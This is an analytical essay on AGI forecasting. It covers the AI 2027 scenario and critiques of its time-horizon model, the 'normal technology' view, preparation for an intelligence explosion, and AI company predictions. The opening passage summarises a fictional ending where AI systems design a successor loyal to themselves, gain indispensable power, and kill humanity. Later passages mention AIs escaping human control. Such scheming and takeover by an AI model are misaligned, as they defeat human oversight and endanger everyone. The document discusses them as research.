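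The story then has two endings. In the first, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor makes itself indispensable to the government. The AIs merge with their Chinese counterpart and, in 2030, kill humanity with biological weapons because people are in the way. In the second, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers* summarises it, OpenBrain slows down to build a safer system. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending by asking at each stage what seemed most plausible. They wrote the second afterwards by asking what would most plausibly leave humans in control from the same starting point, and found it harder to write. They don't recommend either as a plan.

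AI 2027 bases its plot on forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues dated each milestone after the first by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, and then how much AI would shorten the work. If a step would take people four years and AI made research ten times faster throughout, it would take about five months. The forecasts also account for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still take time and computing power.

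Kokotajlo and colleagues also say where they become less confident. Their account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research, and any error in the early estimates compounds. They thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so what takes twelve months in the story might take ten weeks or five years. By the story's October 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than people, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Vinge's followers would have stopped there, but Kokotajlo and colleagues went on because they had found that having to choose the moves taught them more than saying that the AI would somehow win.

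### A curve that reaches infinity in fifty months

The forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027 depended heavily on a measurement by the research organisation METR, which gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A system's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks the system usually completes. According to METR, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

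Suppose that the first doubling takes five months. The second takes 4.5 months, the third 4.05, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

5 + 5(0.9) + 5(0.9)² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 50 months, much as infinitely many doublings of output fit into a finite time in the growth models. A system that starts with one-hour tasks can manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, after 33 months. After 44 months it can manage tasks that would take one person about 500 years. If every doubling took five months instead, the system would not reach the half-year tasks until month 50.

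An infinite time horizon is less absurd than infinite output, because it could mean only that length is no longer an obstacle. Somebody who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one without many new skills, whereas a trainee who can concentrate for ten minutes may have a lot to learn before she can work alone for a day. This is a good reason to think doublings become easier at some point, but it does not establish that they become easier by 10% each time or that the process has already started. The result depends a great deal on the percentage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 100 months, and if each takes 15% less, after 33.

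In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting that its answer hardly depends on how capable AI is now. The starting time horizon does not appear in the sum above, so a system that can do only one-second tasks also reaches an infinite horizon in 50 months. It reaches half-year tasks after 45 months, only a year later than the system that began with one-hour tasks, a starting horizon 3,600 times longer. With steady five-month doublings it would be nearly five years behind. Because the forecast barely changes when its main piece of evidence changes, it mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions. The blogger also pointed out that a curve the team had circulated did not come from the model, and objected to attaching such a fragile model to such a gripping story.

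Lifland accepted some of these points and corrected the model, but still argued that progress would speed up. The corrections pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year and a half, and the *AI 2027* website now carries a note about the mistaken curve. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method still had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon full automation of coding would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extend that trend.

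FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the original timelines, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. The forecasters therefore disagreed from the start, but the story's dates could not show this because a story can give each event only one date.

### How the dates have held up

Kokotajlo's team has left an unusually good record of how its forecasts changed. In July 2025 Lifland's median for an AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all intellectual work was 2033, and by November it was 2035. By early 2026 Kokotajlo expected coding to be fully automated in late 2029. Coding systems then improved faster than both men expected, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for full automation of coding up to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.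 Unlike Koselleck's believers in the end of the world, these forecasters moved their dates later when they found errors and earlier when progress was faster than they expected.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each of their measurable claims about 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software, but the best system managed 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had forecast. Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 also held up. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but struggled to win users for them.

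Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast and may have been generous, but they published every item and chose an averaging method that gave a lower score than the alternative. The result for time horizons is harder to judge, because real progress was 34% slower than the curve they had mistakenly published but 4% faster than a central run of the model they had meant to use. The forecast can look poor or excellent depending on the comparison, though readers in April 2025 had seen only the mistaken curve.

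In a report in autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

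This update depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the bottom of that range the five-month lead would shrink or vanish. Some of the other evidence comes from staff who report how much AI helps them, and such reports can be badly wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a METR trial in which experienced programmers used the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, so the trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, but it is a good reason to check their beliefs against their output.

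Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extending METR's recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, while extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These dates are close, but the methods share much of their data. Even if 2027 turns out to be right, that would not make the curve titotal criticised a good argument for it.

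Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on political questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have worked well. Todd wrote that he had also expected too little.

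These results are strongest for things with a measurable trend, such as test scores and revenue. The scenario's account of Chinese policy in 2026 depends instead on when the country's leader would overcome his distaste for software companies, which a forecaster can know little about even after predicting every benchmark correctly.

### A slower future

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month that *AI 2027* appeared. By "normal" they meant that AI would change society through the same slow process as earlier technologies, with people in control of it. They would also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

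They separate steps that discussions of AGI tend to merge. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. Different things limit the speed of each step. Factory owners who first bought electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the work, which required new buildings and differently trained managers. Sarma and colleagues put the delay between adoption and higher productivity across American manufacturing at two to four decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last steps to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because regulators, insurers and the public want to see that a system is safe before they let it act alone.

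If they are right, ordinary forecasting works well for most purposes. A health ministry deciding how many radiologists to train for 2040 can track what radiologists still do at the first hospitals to adopt AI, and adjust the number of training places every few years. It would not need to know when AGI will arrive. An AI researcher's forecast of AGI by 2030 and an economist's forecast of no large effect on employment before 2045 could both come true, even though they seem to conflict.

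The analogy with electricity has limits. An office with internet access needs no new wiring to use a new AI model, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A very capable system might also make some of the changes that adoption requires, such as rewriting a firm's software or training its staff. More importantly, the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen before diffusion matters, because OpenBrain's systems speed up research inside OpenBrain, which is eager to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research also needs feedback from the world, and that a more intelligent system does not automatically have more power. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI can already speed up AI research a good deal, which counts against a strong version of the first reply. But the estimate does not show how quickly other institutions, such as hospitals, will change.

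The essay's main claim would be refuted if employment fell sharply across many professions within two or three years of AI becoming able to do the work, if regulators let AI make dangerous decisions unsupervised almost as soon as it could, or if research sped up severalfold without more experiments or computing power. Missing productivity gains would be weak evidence for now because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, they fit both a slow technology and the early years of one that later transforms everything.

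The two teams compared their views in a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, and agreed on more than readers might have expected. They thought that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that most existing tests would soon be too easy for it, though it might still fail at some mundane tasks. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, and that such systems should not control critical infrastructure or make the most important decisions. They supported more openness from AI companies and more expertise in government, and thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

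The two teams' most useful agreement was that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (roughly, a system that can do everything people can) existed, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They disagree about how soon such a system will come and how likely it is to arrive suddenly. Both have an idea of what would make ordinary forecasts fail and can look for signs of it, so neither holds that the next ten years are impossible to forecast in principle.

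### What the methods can support

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of forecasting AGI and find none of them mature. They report that language models drafted most of the paper and that human researchers then checked it.

Surveys of AI researchers are the oldest method of forecasting AGI. In 2022 the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. But for the full automation of labour, the median answer in 2023 was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but the 69-year difference suggests that wording matters a great deal. On Metaculus, the typical date for AGI, under a rather easy definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

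On Metaculus, the forecast time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about seven over six years. This suggests that forecasters were responding to something, though they may have overreacted or copied one another. Earlier predictions were closer to the sceptics' complaint that AGI is always twenty years away. A study of 95 of them found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, and that experts did no better than anyone else.

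Another approach is to ask about AI's effects. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of experts it surveys repeatedly. The median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century", a class that includes electricity. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and far below the impact *AI 2027* describes. The experts answered before the surprises of 2026.

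Sarma and colleagues trust the growth of computing power and the general shift towards earlier dates much more than any particular year. They therefore advise governments to treat forecasts as military planners treat a possible attack, preparing for what is plausible and serious without waiting for agreement on the odds. They also suggest deciding in advance which events should prompt a new plan. For example, a ministry that assumes AGI is decades away would have to reconsider once AI could finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or did more than half the work in AI research. This approach fails if those events and the emergency happen together, and they concede that the shortest timelines might leave no time to observe and adjust.

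Some forecasters largely leave AGI out of their forecasts. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to predict how many AI systems will have traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that make people wonder whether the systems deserve moral consideration. Shiller makes one estimate from the likely demand for virtual friends, secretaries and the like, and another from the likely supply of chips. Both suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller accepts that AGI might put a "radical kink" in these numbers but does not try hard to describe the futures in which it does.

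This is reasonable for 2030. Shiller argues that even AGI in 2027 would take time to spread, because supply chains and power stations would not change overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument, but Shiller takes an early AGI seriously. The estimate for 2050 is narrower than it seems, because it gives the number of digital minds only if the trend continues. Anyone who believes Lifland's latest forecast should expect the trend to change more than twenty years before then. The estimate is still better than none, provided that anyone who quotes its figure of billions also states this condition.

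### Whether a vivid story widens the view

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

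A reader of *AI 2027* is in a similar position. The theft of the model explains the arms race, which explains why the committee dares not stop, and by the time the story reaches 2030 the whole sequence may feel close to inevitable. But becoming more confident is not always a mistake. A reader who had never considered that a company might keep its best AI for its own research has learned of a real possibility and should take it into account. OpenAI's mathematical papers, for instance, came from an unreleased model. It would be a mistake, though, to become as confident in the whole story as in that one part.

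Readers fixed on the one year in the title, although Kokotajlo and colleagues had explained their uncertainty from the beginning in boxes beside the story. In November 2025 they added a note to their introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would come and that 2027 had only been the most likely year.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the journalist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States might pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped. The fictional committee gives the same reason for continuing in the ending where everyone dies. Vance had read the story and still held the view that leads to disaster in it. We can't tell from one interview how the scenario affected his thinking, since American politicians worried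 about China long before it was published.

Exercises in which people have to act provide better evidence about officials. Sarma and colleagues describe a series of these from 2024, in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A scenario gives readers both a definition and a date before they begin to discuss what to do. An official who knows only the *AI 2027* scenario may therefore reject policies that take ten years to work without ever deciding that there isn't enough time for them.

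Kokotajlo's team has since written a second scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A," which describes what the team thinks should happen. The United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, verify each other's compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). A second scenario should reduce the first one's influence, and this one at least gives officials something to aim for.

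Even the slow future is very fast. In the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone who has read all of the team's scenarios will have pictured superintelligence arriving in several ways, but never a 2035 without an upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such a future, but in an essay about adoption rates rather than a scenario. A month-by-month account of slow adoption, such as a hospital spending 2031 in a dispute with its insurer over diagnostic software, would find fewer readers but might be more useful to people who run hospitals.

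## Deciding what to prepare before an intelligence explosion

A planner who distrusts every date in *AI 2027* still has to decide what to work on this year. They can ask which work would be wasted if very capable AI arrived soon, and which would be impossible to do afterwards. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask this about the world as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They wrote it for Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligence.

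MacAskill and Moorhouse think people will have to deal with some problems before AI can solve them, even if alignment succeeds. Alignment means giving AI systems the aims that people intend them to have. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is common among people who expect superintelligence to believe that only alignment matters, because people will lose control for good if it fails and AI will solve all the other problems if it succeeds. They also admit that nobody may have imagined most of the technologies involved, so they need a way to plan for a period they cannot describe.

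### A century in ten years

They begin by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

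If everything sped up tenfold, including Kennedy's thinking, history would be the same but shorter. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. In another version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The argument that a century of research could fit into a decade is mostly arithmetic. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. At that rate, the next hundred years will contain more than 1,200 times as much research as this year. Doing it all in ten years would take about 120 times this year's effort on average. If effort grew steadily from today's level, it would have to be several hundred times higher by the end of the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the required increase is 600 times or more, using a model from growth economics in which ideas become harder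 to find and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way.

They estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, with a tenfold gain from greater efficiency and a 2.5-fold gain from additional chips. In their cautious scenario, AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing, it does not speed up its own improvement, and the remaining trends slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That is a thousand times more than they require, even after they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

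The arithmetic is less secure where research needs more than thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so enough progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. That may justify the figure of a century, but not the thought experiment, because a hundred years of new mathematics would not force anyone to make a decision in twenty minutes. Most of the dangers they list involve weapons, factories or spacecraft rather than mathematics alone. Their better replies are that they expect AI to design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and eventually direct robots that build more robots. It is hard to say how much this would speed up progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption applies to whatever the AI invents.

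### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse call developments "grand challenges" if their handling would greatly affect how well the future goes. AI systems might escape human control. Terrorists might engineer a pandemic, or an army might build a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth and fit them all in one large aircraft hangar. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can abandon them, but an automated army could stay loyal forever. AI might persuade people of falsehoods, or make them so wary of persuasion that they ignored good advice. If AI systems deserved rights, giving each copy a vote would let whichever system copied itself fastest decide elections. The list also includes opportunities, such as sharing enormous wealth, and challenges that nobody has thought of yet.

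Nobody could prepare for all of this at once, and some of it can wait. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology until later, because it will probably arrive late in the explosion, when much better AI can help, though they still want a few people to understand it. They give several reasons for starting early on other problems.

| Reason to start early | Example |
|---|---|
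| The problem comes before AI that could solve it | A small group uses fairly capable AI to seize a government |
| People are setting precedents now | International rules on autonomous weapons |
| The work takes years, however good the advice | Negotiating a treaty or training officials |
| Rivals will bargain only while the winner is unknown | The United States and China agree to share the benefits of superintelligence |
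| Early work brings forward useful help from AI | Civil servants get permission to use the best models |

The search for new drugs can largely wait. Suppose that AI able to find promising molecules very quickly arrives in 2032. A chemist who finds one by hand in 2029 has gained about three years for the patients who need it, which may save many lives, but the AI would have found it anyway, so waiting doesn't lose the opportunity. That is a reason to put less money into searching by hand, though not to stop, since the AI may come late or not at all. People who would leave climate change to future AI reason in a similar way. Even in medicine, some work should start now. Good data would let companies train useful AI sooner, so a hospital that organizes its records this year may help new drugs arrive earlier.

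MacAskill and Moorhouse would start on rules for resources in space before medicine, even though the rules seem much less urgent. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that built solar farms and factories across the solar system could come to dwarf every other country without attacking anyone. The others would then have little power to object. Governments are also discussing space law now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted for nearly sixty years.

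The rules need not describe the technology in advance. Governments could agree to require United Nations approval for any claim to resources in space, but only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They could also ban missions to other stars until most countries consent. Such a ban would let people postpone the otherwise urgent question of who owns the stars until superintelligence could help them settle it.

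An agreement to share resources is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country's benefit from resources rises with their square root, so four times the resources make it only twice as well off. If owning everything is worth 1, then a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Both rivals should prefer the guarantee before the outcome is known, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

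Uncertainty about who will win in space may already be fading. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, the researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. China might still pull ahead in industry on Earth, so each country could have something to offer the other. A harder problem is that a winner strong enough to take everything may also be strong enough to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help make such promises credible. But the countries have to make their deal before anyone has won, and AI good enough to enforce it might not exist until afterwards.

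### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion to prepare for. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he is willing to assume that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the claim that an explosion will then take it far beyond ours, perhaps by as much as ours is beyond a mouse's. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it.

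One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the power of their chips from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took about eighteen times as much research at the end of that period as at the start. Transistors are now about ten times as wide as an atom, so physics limits how much smaller they can get. He also says, like the economists, that bottlenecks would slow growth.

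Thorstad also argues that faster computers do not bring a matching increase in intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady improvement. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

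These facts weaken an argument that Nick Bostrom made in 2014, using this formula:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

If AI does the designing, effort rises with its intelligence, I. If difficulty stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. Bostrom assumed that difficulty would fall in proportion to 1/I. The AI's own contribution to the rate of improvement is then proportional to I², as in the economists' curves that reach infinity, and in his example intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He supported the assumption by imagining that a roughly constant effort had kept doubling the power of computers. But that effort had risen about eighteenfold, so Thorstad is clearly right that the history of chips suggests difficulty increases.

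Thorstad's objections apply less to MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose argument requires very large numbers of AI systems to do what human researchers do, but doesn't require AI to become vastly more intelligent than people. Their model also already assumes that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims of this kind, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. The objection about bottlenecks still applies to both arguments.

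Some of the evidence since then favours the believers. OpenAI's mathematical papers show that AI can do original research, which Thorstad had assumed only for the sake of argument. They also complicate his comparison of research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and a new angler cannot bring them back. AI found plenty of new results in some areas that mathematicians had already worked on for decades. The remaining problems may still get harder quickly, and success in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, is weak evidence about drug trials.

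Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of machine ability that had risen exponentially. They can now point to METR's time horizons, which have doubled every few months. But the computing power used to train leading models has also risen exponentially, by about 4.5 times a year, so the trend in time horizons is not yet evidence that a given amount of effort produces ever more progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is better evidence of a feedback loop. But that is only one doubling, and Thorstad asks his opponents to justify a long series of them.

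Another recent development could support either side. In Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman describes models that keep improving when they use far more computing power on a problem than they did on almost any single problem in training. A company could therefore put huge resources into one valuable question, such as how to train AI more efficiently, so Tillman expects the most impressive abilities to advance faster. But if each further gain takes ten times as much computing power, these improvements fit the pattern that Thorstad found in chess and weather forecasting.

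Thorstad adds that if powerful AI is further away, there is a case for leaving the work to later generations. They will know more, probably be richer, and not waste effort on safety methods for obsolete systems. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules in 2026 for the machines of 2060. It is a weaker argument against a space treaty, because governments will find an agreement hard to renegotiate whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

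### Acting without knowing the consequences

A person may be sure that an intelligence explosion is coming and still doubt that anyone can tell which preparations would help. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about the long-run consequences of what we do. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* explain, many actions affect which people will exist, either directly or through other events. Those people's lives have further effects, and the consequences we can foresee are tiny by comparison.

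In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a man who stops on his way home to help an old lady across the road. He slightly delays other people, who delay others, until a couple somewhere conceives a child a few seconds later than they would have done. A different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the man's kindness.

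Such effects are more likely to spread than to fade with time, because the child may have children. We also can't expect them to cancel out. Suppose each effect makes the world better or worse by one unit, at random. After 100 effects, the total will on average be about 8 units from zero, and after 10,000 effects about 80. We therefore have almost no idea whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

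Greaves replies that the man can still make a reasonable decision. He has no more reason to think that a tyrant will be born if he stops than if he walks on. If he gives the two possibilities equal weight, they cancel out in his expectations, though not in fact, and he is left with the good of helping her. Lenman objects that giving equal weight to possibilities we know nothing about can lead to contradictions. Before seeing a book of unknown colour, someone might put the chance that it is red at one half, because it is either red or not, or at one in ten, because there are ten colours. Greaves thinks the method is sound in cases like the old lady's. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 reply to Greaves, argues that she cannot separate these easy cases from harder ones and that the problem is worse than she believes.

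Greaves is most troubled by cases where we have specific reasons to expect important effects in opposite directions and do not know how to weigh them. Giving both sides equal weight does not help, because there is evidence for each. She thinks this problem is especially pressing for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. MacAskill helped found that movement, and his paper with Moorhouse contains several examples. Putting all AGI development into a single project could stop rivals from cutting corners on safety, but it could also give a few people enormous power. Granting AI systems rights might give them less reason to rebel but more power to do so. Speeding up research on algorithms today might make the explosion safer by leaving fewer sudden improvements for later, or it might only bring the danger closer.

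One response is to choose actions that keep options open, which may need much less foresight. Suppose a town could build on a meadow, gaining 10 if the population grows and losing 6 if it does not. With even odds, building now has an expected value of 2. If the council waits until it knows, it builds only if the population grows, and the expected value is 5, minus any loss from the delay. The council can see the advantage of waiting without predicting the population, as long as it knows that building is hard to reverse and that it will learn something useful in time.

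The same reasoning supports a pause on missions to other stars and, most of all, preventing any small group from taking permanent control, since that would close nearly every other option. Bostrom worried in 1998 that people might be unable to tell how to bring about a good future, but they could still avoid giving up control over it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better forecasting tools and more capable public officials.

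The Geneva Protocol suggests that a broad rule can outlast its makers' knowledge, especially if they have already seen something like the danger. Governments signed it in June 1925, the first year of the thought experiment, to ban the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The delegates had seen gas used in the First World War. They did not know that genes were made of DNA, let alone that anyone might edit them, yet the ban still covers engineered germs. It did not stop Italy from using gas in Ethiopia ten years later, and it did not cover atomic bombs.

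People who try to keep options open still face cluelessness about the results. Pausing activity in space might give people time to think, or give a dictator time to catch up. Delaying a dangerous technology may also delay a cure. People also need some foresight to know which options matter. For example, a council that has never heard of floods may protect its meadow and sell the land it needs for a dyke.

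### What the agenda has changed

The research group Forethought says on its *Donate* page that its staff advise people at AI companies and have contributed to the International AI Safety Report. It also says its work led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a venture fund for AI safety. The results it lists do not include any laws or treaties.

Forethought says that 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the charity says it put AI-enabled power grabs near the top and added emerging challenges from AI. When Small Wars Journal (2026) printed the list in January, extreme concentration of power was second, the emerging challenges were fourth,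 global health was eighth and climate change was ninth. The emerging challenges include digital minds and space governance, both of which MacAskill and Moorhouse had singled out. 80,000 Hours also names Forethought among the advisers it draws on.

So the agenda has had influence, but between organisations that already had close ties. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, and Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the charity's guide to the problem, as she says in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. It is harder to find evidence that the agenda has changed the plans of people who did not already share its assumptions.

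In a July 2026 podcast, MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Tom Davidson discussed whether large donors should save their funds for the intelligence explosion. A donor who waits may be able to buy far more research with the same money, but may miss the years when a small grant could have influenced a treaty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this preparation is like home insurance, in that little is lost if the house never burns down. That is true of training civil servants to use AI, but less true when a small organisation has to choose what to study. 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AGI. It has since stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, and acknowledges that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. If AGI is slow to arrive, readers choosing between careers in malaria control and climate policy will have to rely on increasingly old advice.

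## How AI companies describe AGI and write it into contracts

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted rapid progress in medicine five months before MacAskill and Moorhouse pictured a similar speedup, a century of progress in ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI had published a shorter essay about superintelligence a few weeks before Amodei. Unlike essayists, companies that sign contracts about AGI have to say how anyone will know that it has arrived. From 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which valuable rights depended on the answer.

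### What Altman and Amodei predicted

In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, Altman (2024) predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. He wrote that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, had worked and kept improving predictably as companies put more resources into it. He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from publication would be March 2030, and five thousand would be June 2038. According to Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he also warned that if computing power stayed scarce, wars might break out and AI might become a tool for rich people.

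*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett), which compares the two essays, dates Altman's to October 2024 in one place and to 23 September in another. The September date is correct, and it is still visible in Grosser's (2024) *The Intelligence Age*, an artwork named after the essay that blacks out most of a printout of the original page. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) reported the forecast the day after the essay appeared.

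In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work by itself for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

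Amodei argues that such a system would not transform the world within days. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks a world with plenty of intelligence would run short of other things. Cells take time to grow, physicists lack data that only a bigger particle accelerator could supply, some systems are chaotic, people have laws and habits, and nothing travels faster than light. For each field, he asks how much difference extra intelligence would make, and how soon.

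Amodei thinks powerful AI would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that a few discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress, and researchers often could have made them sooner. For example, biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

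He is even open to a thousand years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, though the average speed is the same. The shorter period matters because a laboratory can run a thousand mouse experiments side by side, but it can't finish a two-year experiment in one year.

Some of Amodei's medical predictions go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred. Amodei thinks a fall of 95% or more is possible, which would take almost 150 years. He also calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, most of that rise came from fewer children dying, whereas living to 150 would require slowing ageing. AI might beat these trends, but the trends are not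 much evidence that it will.

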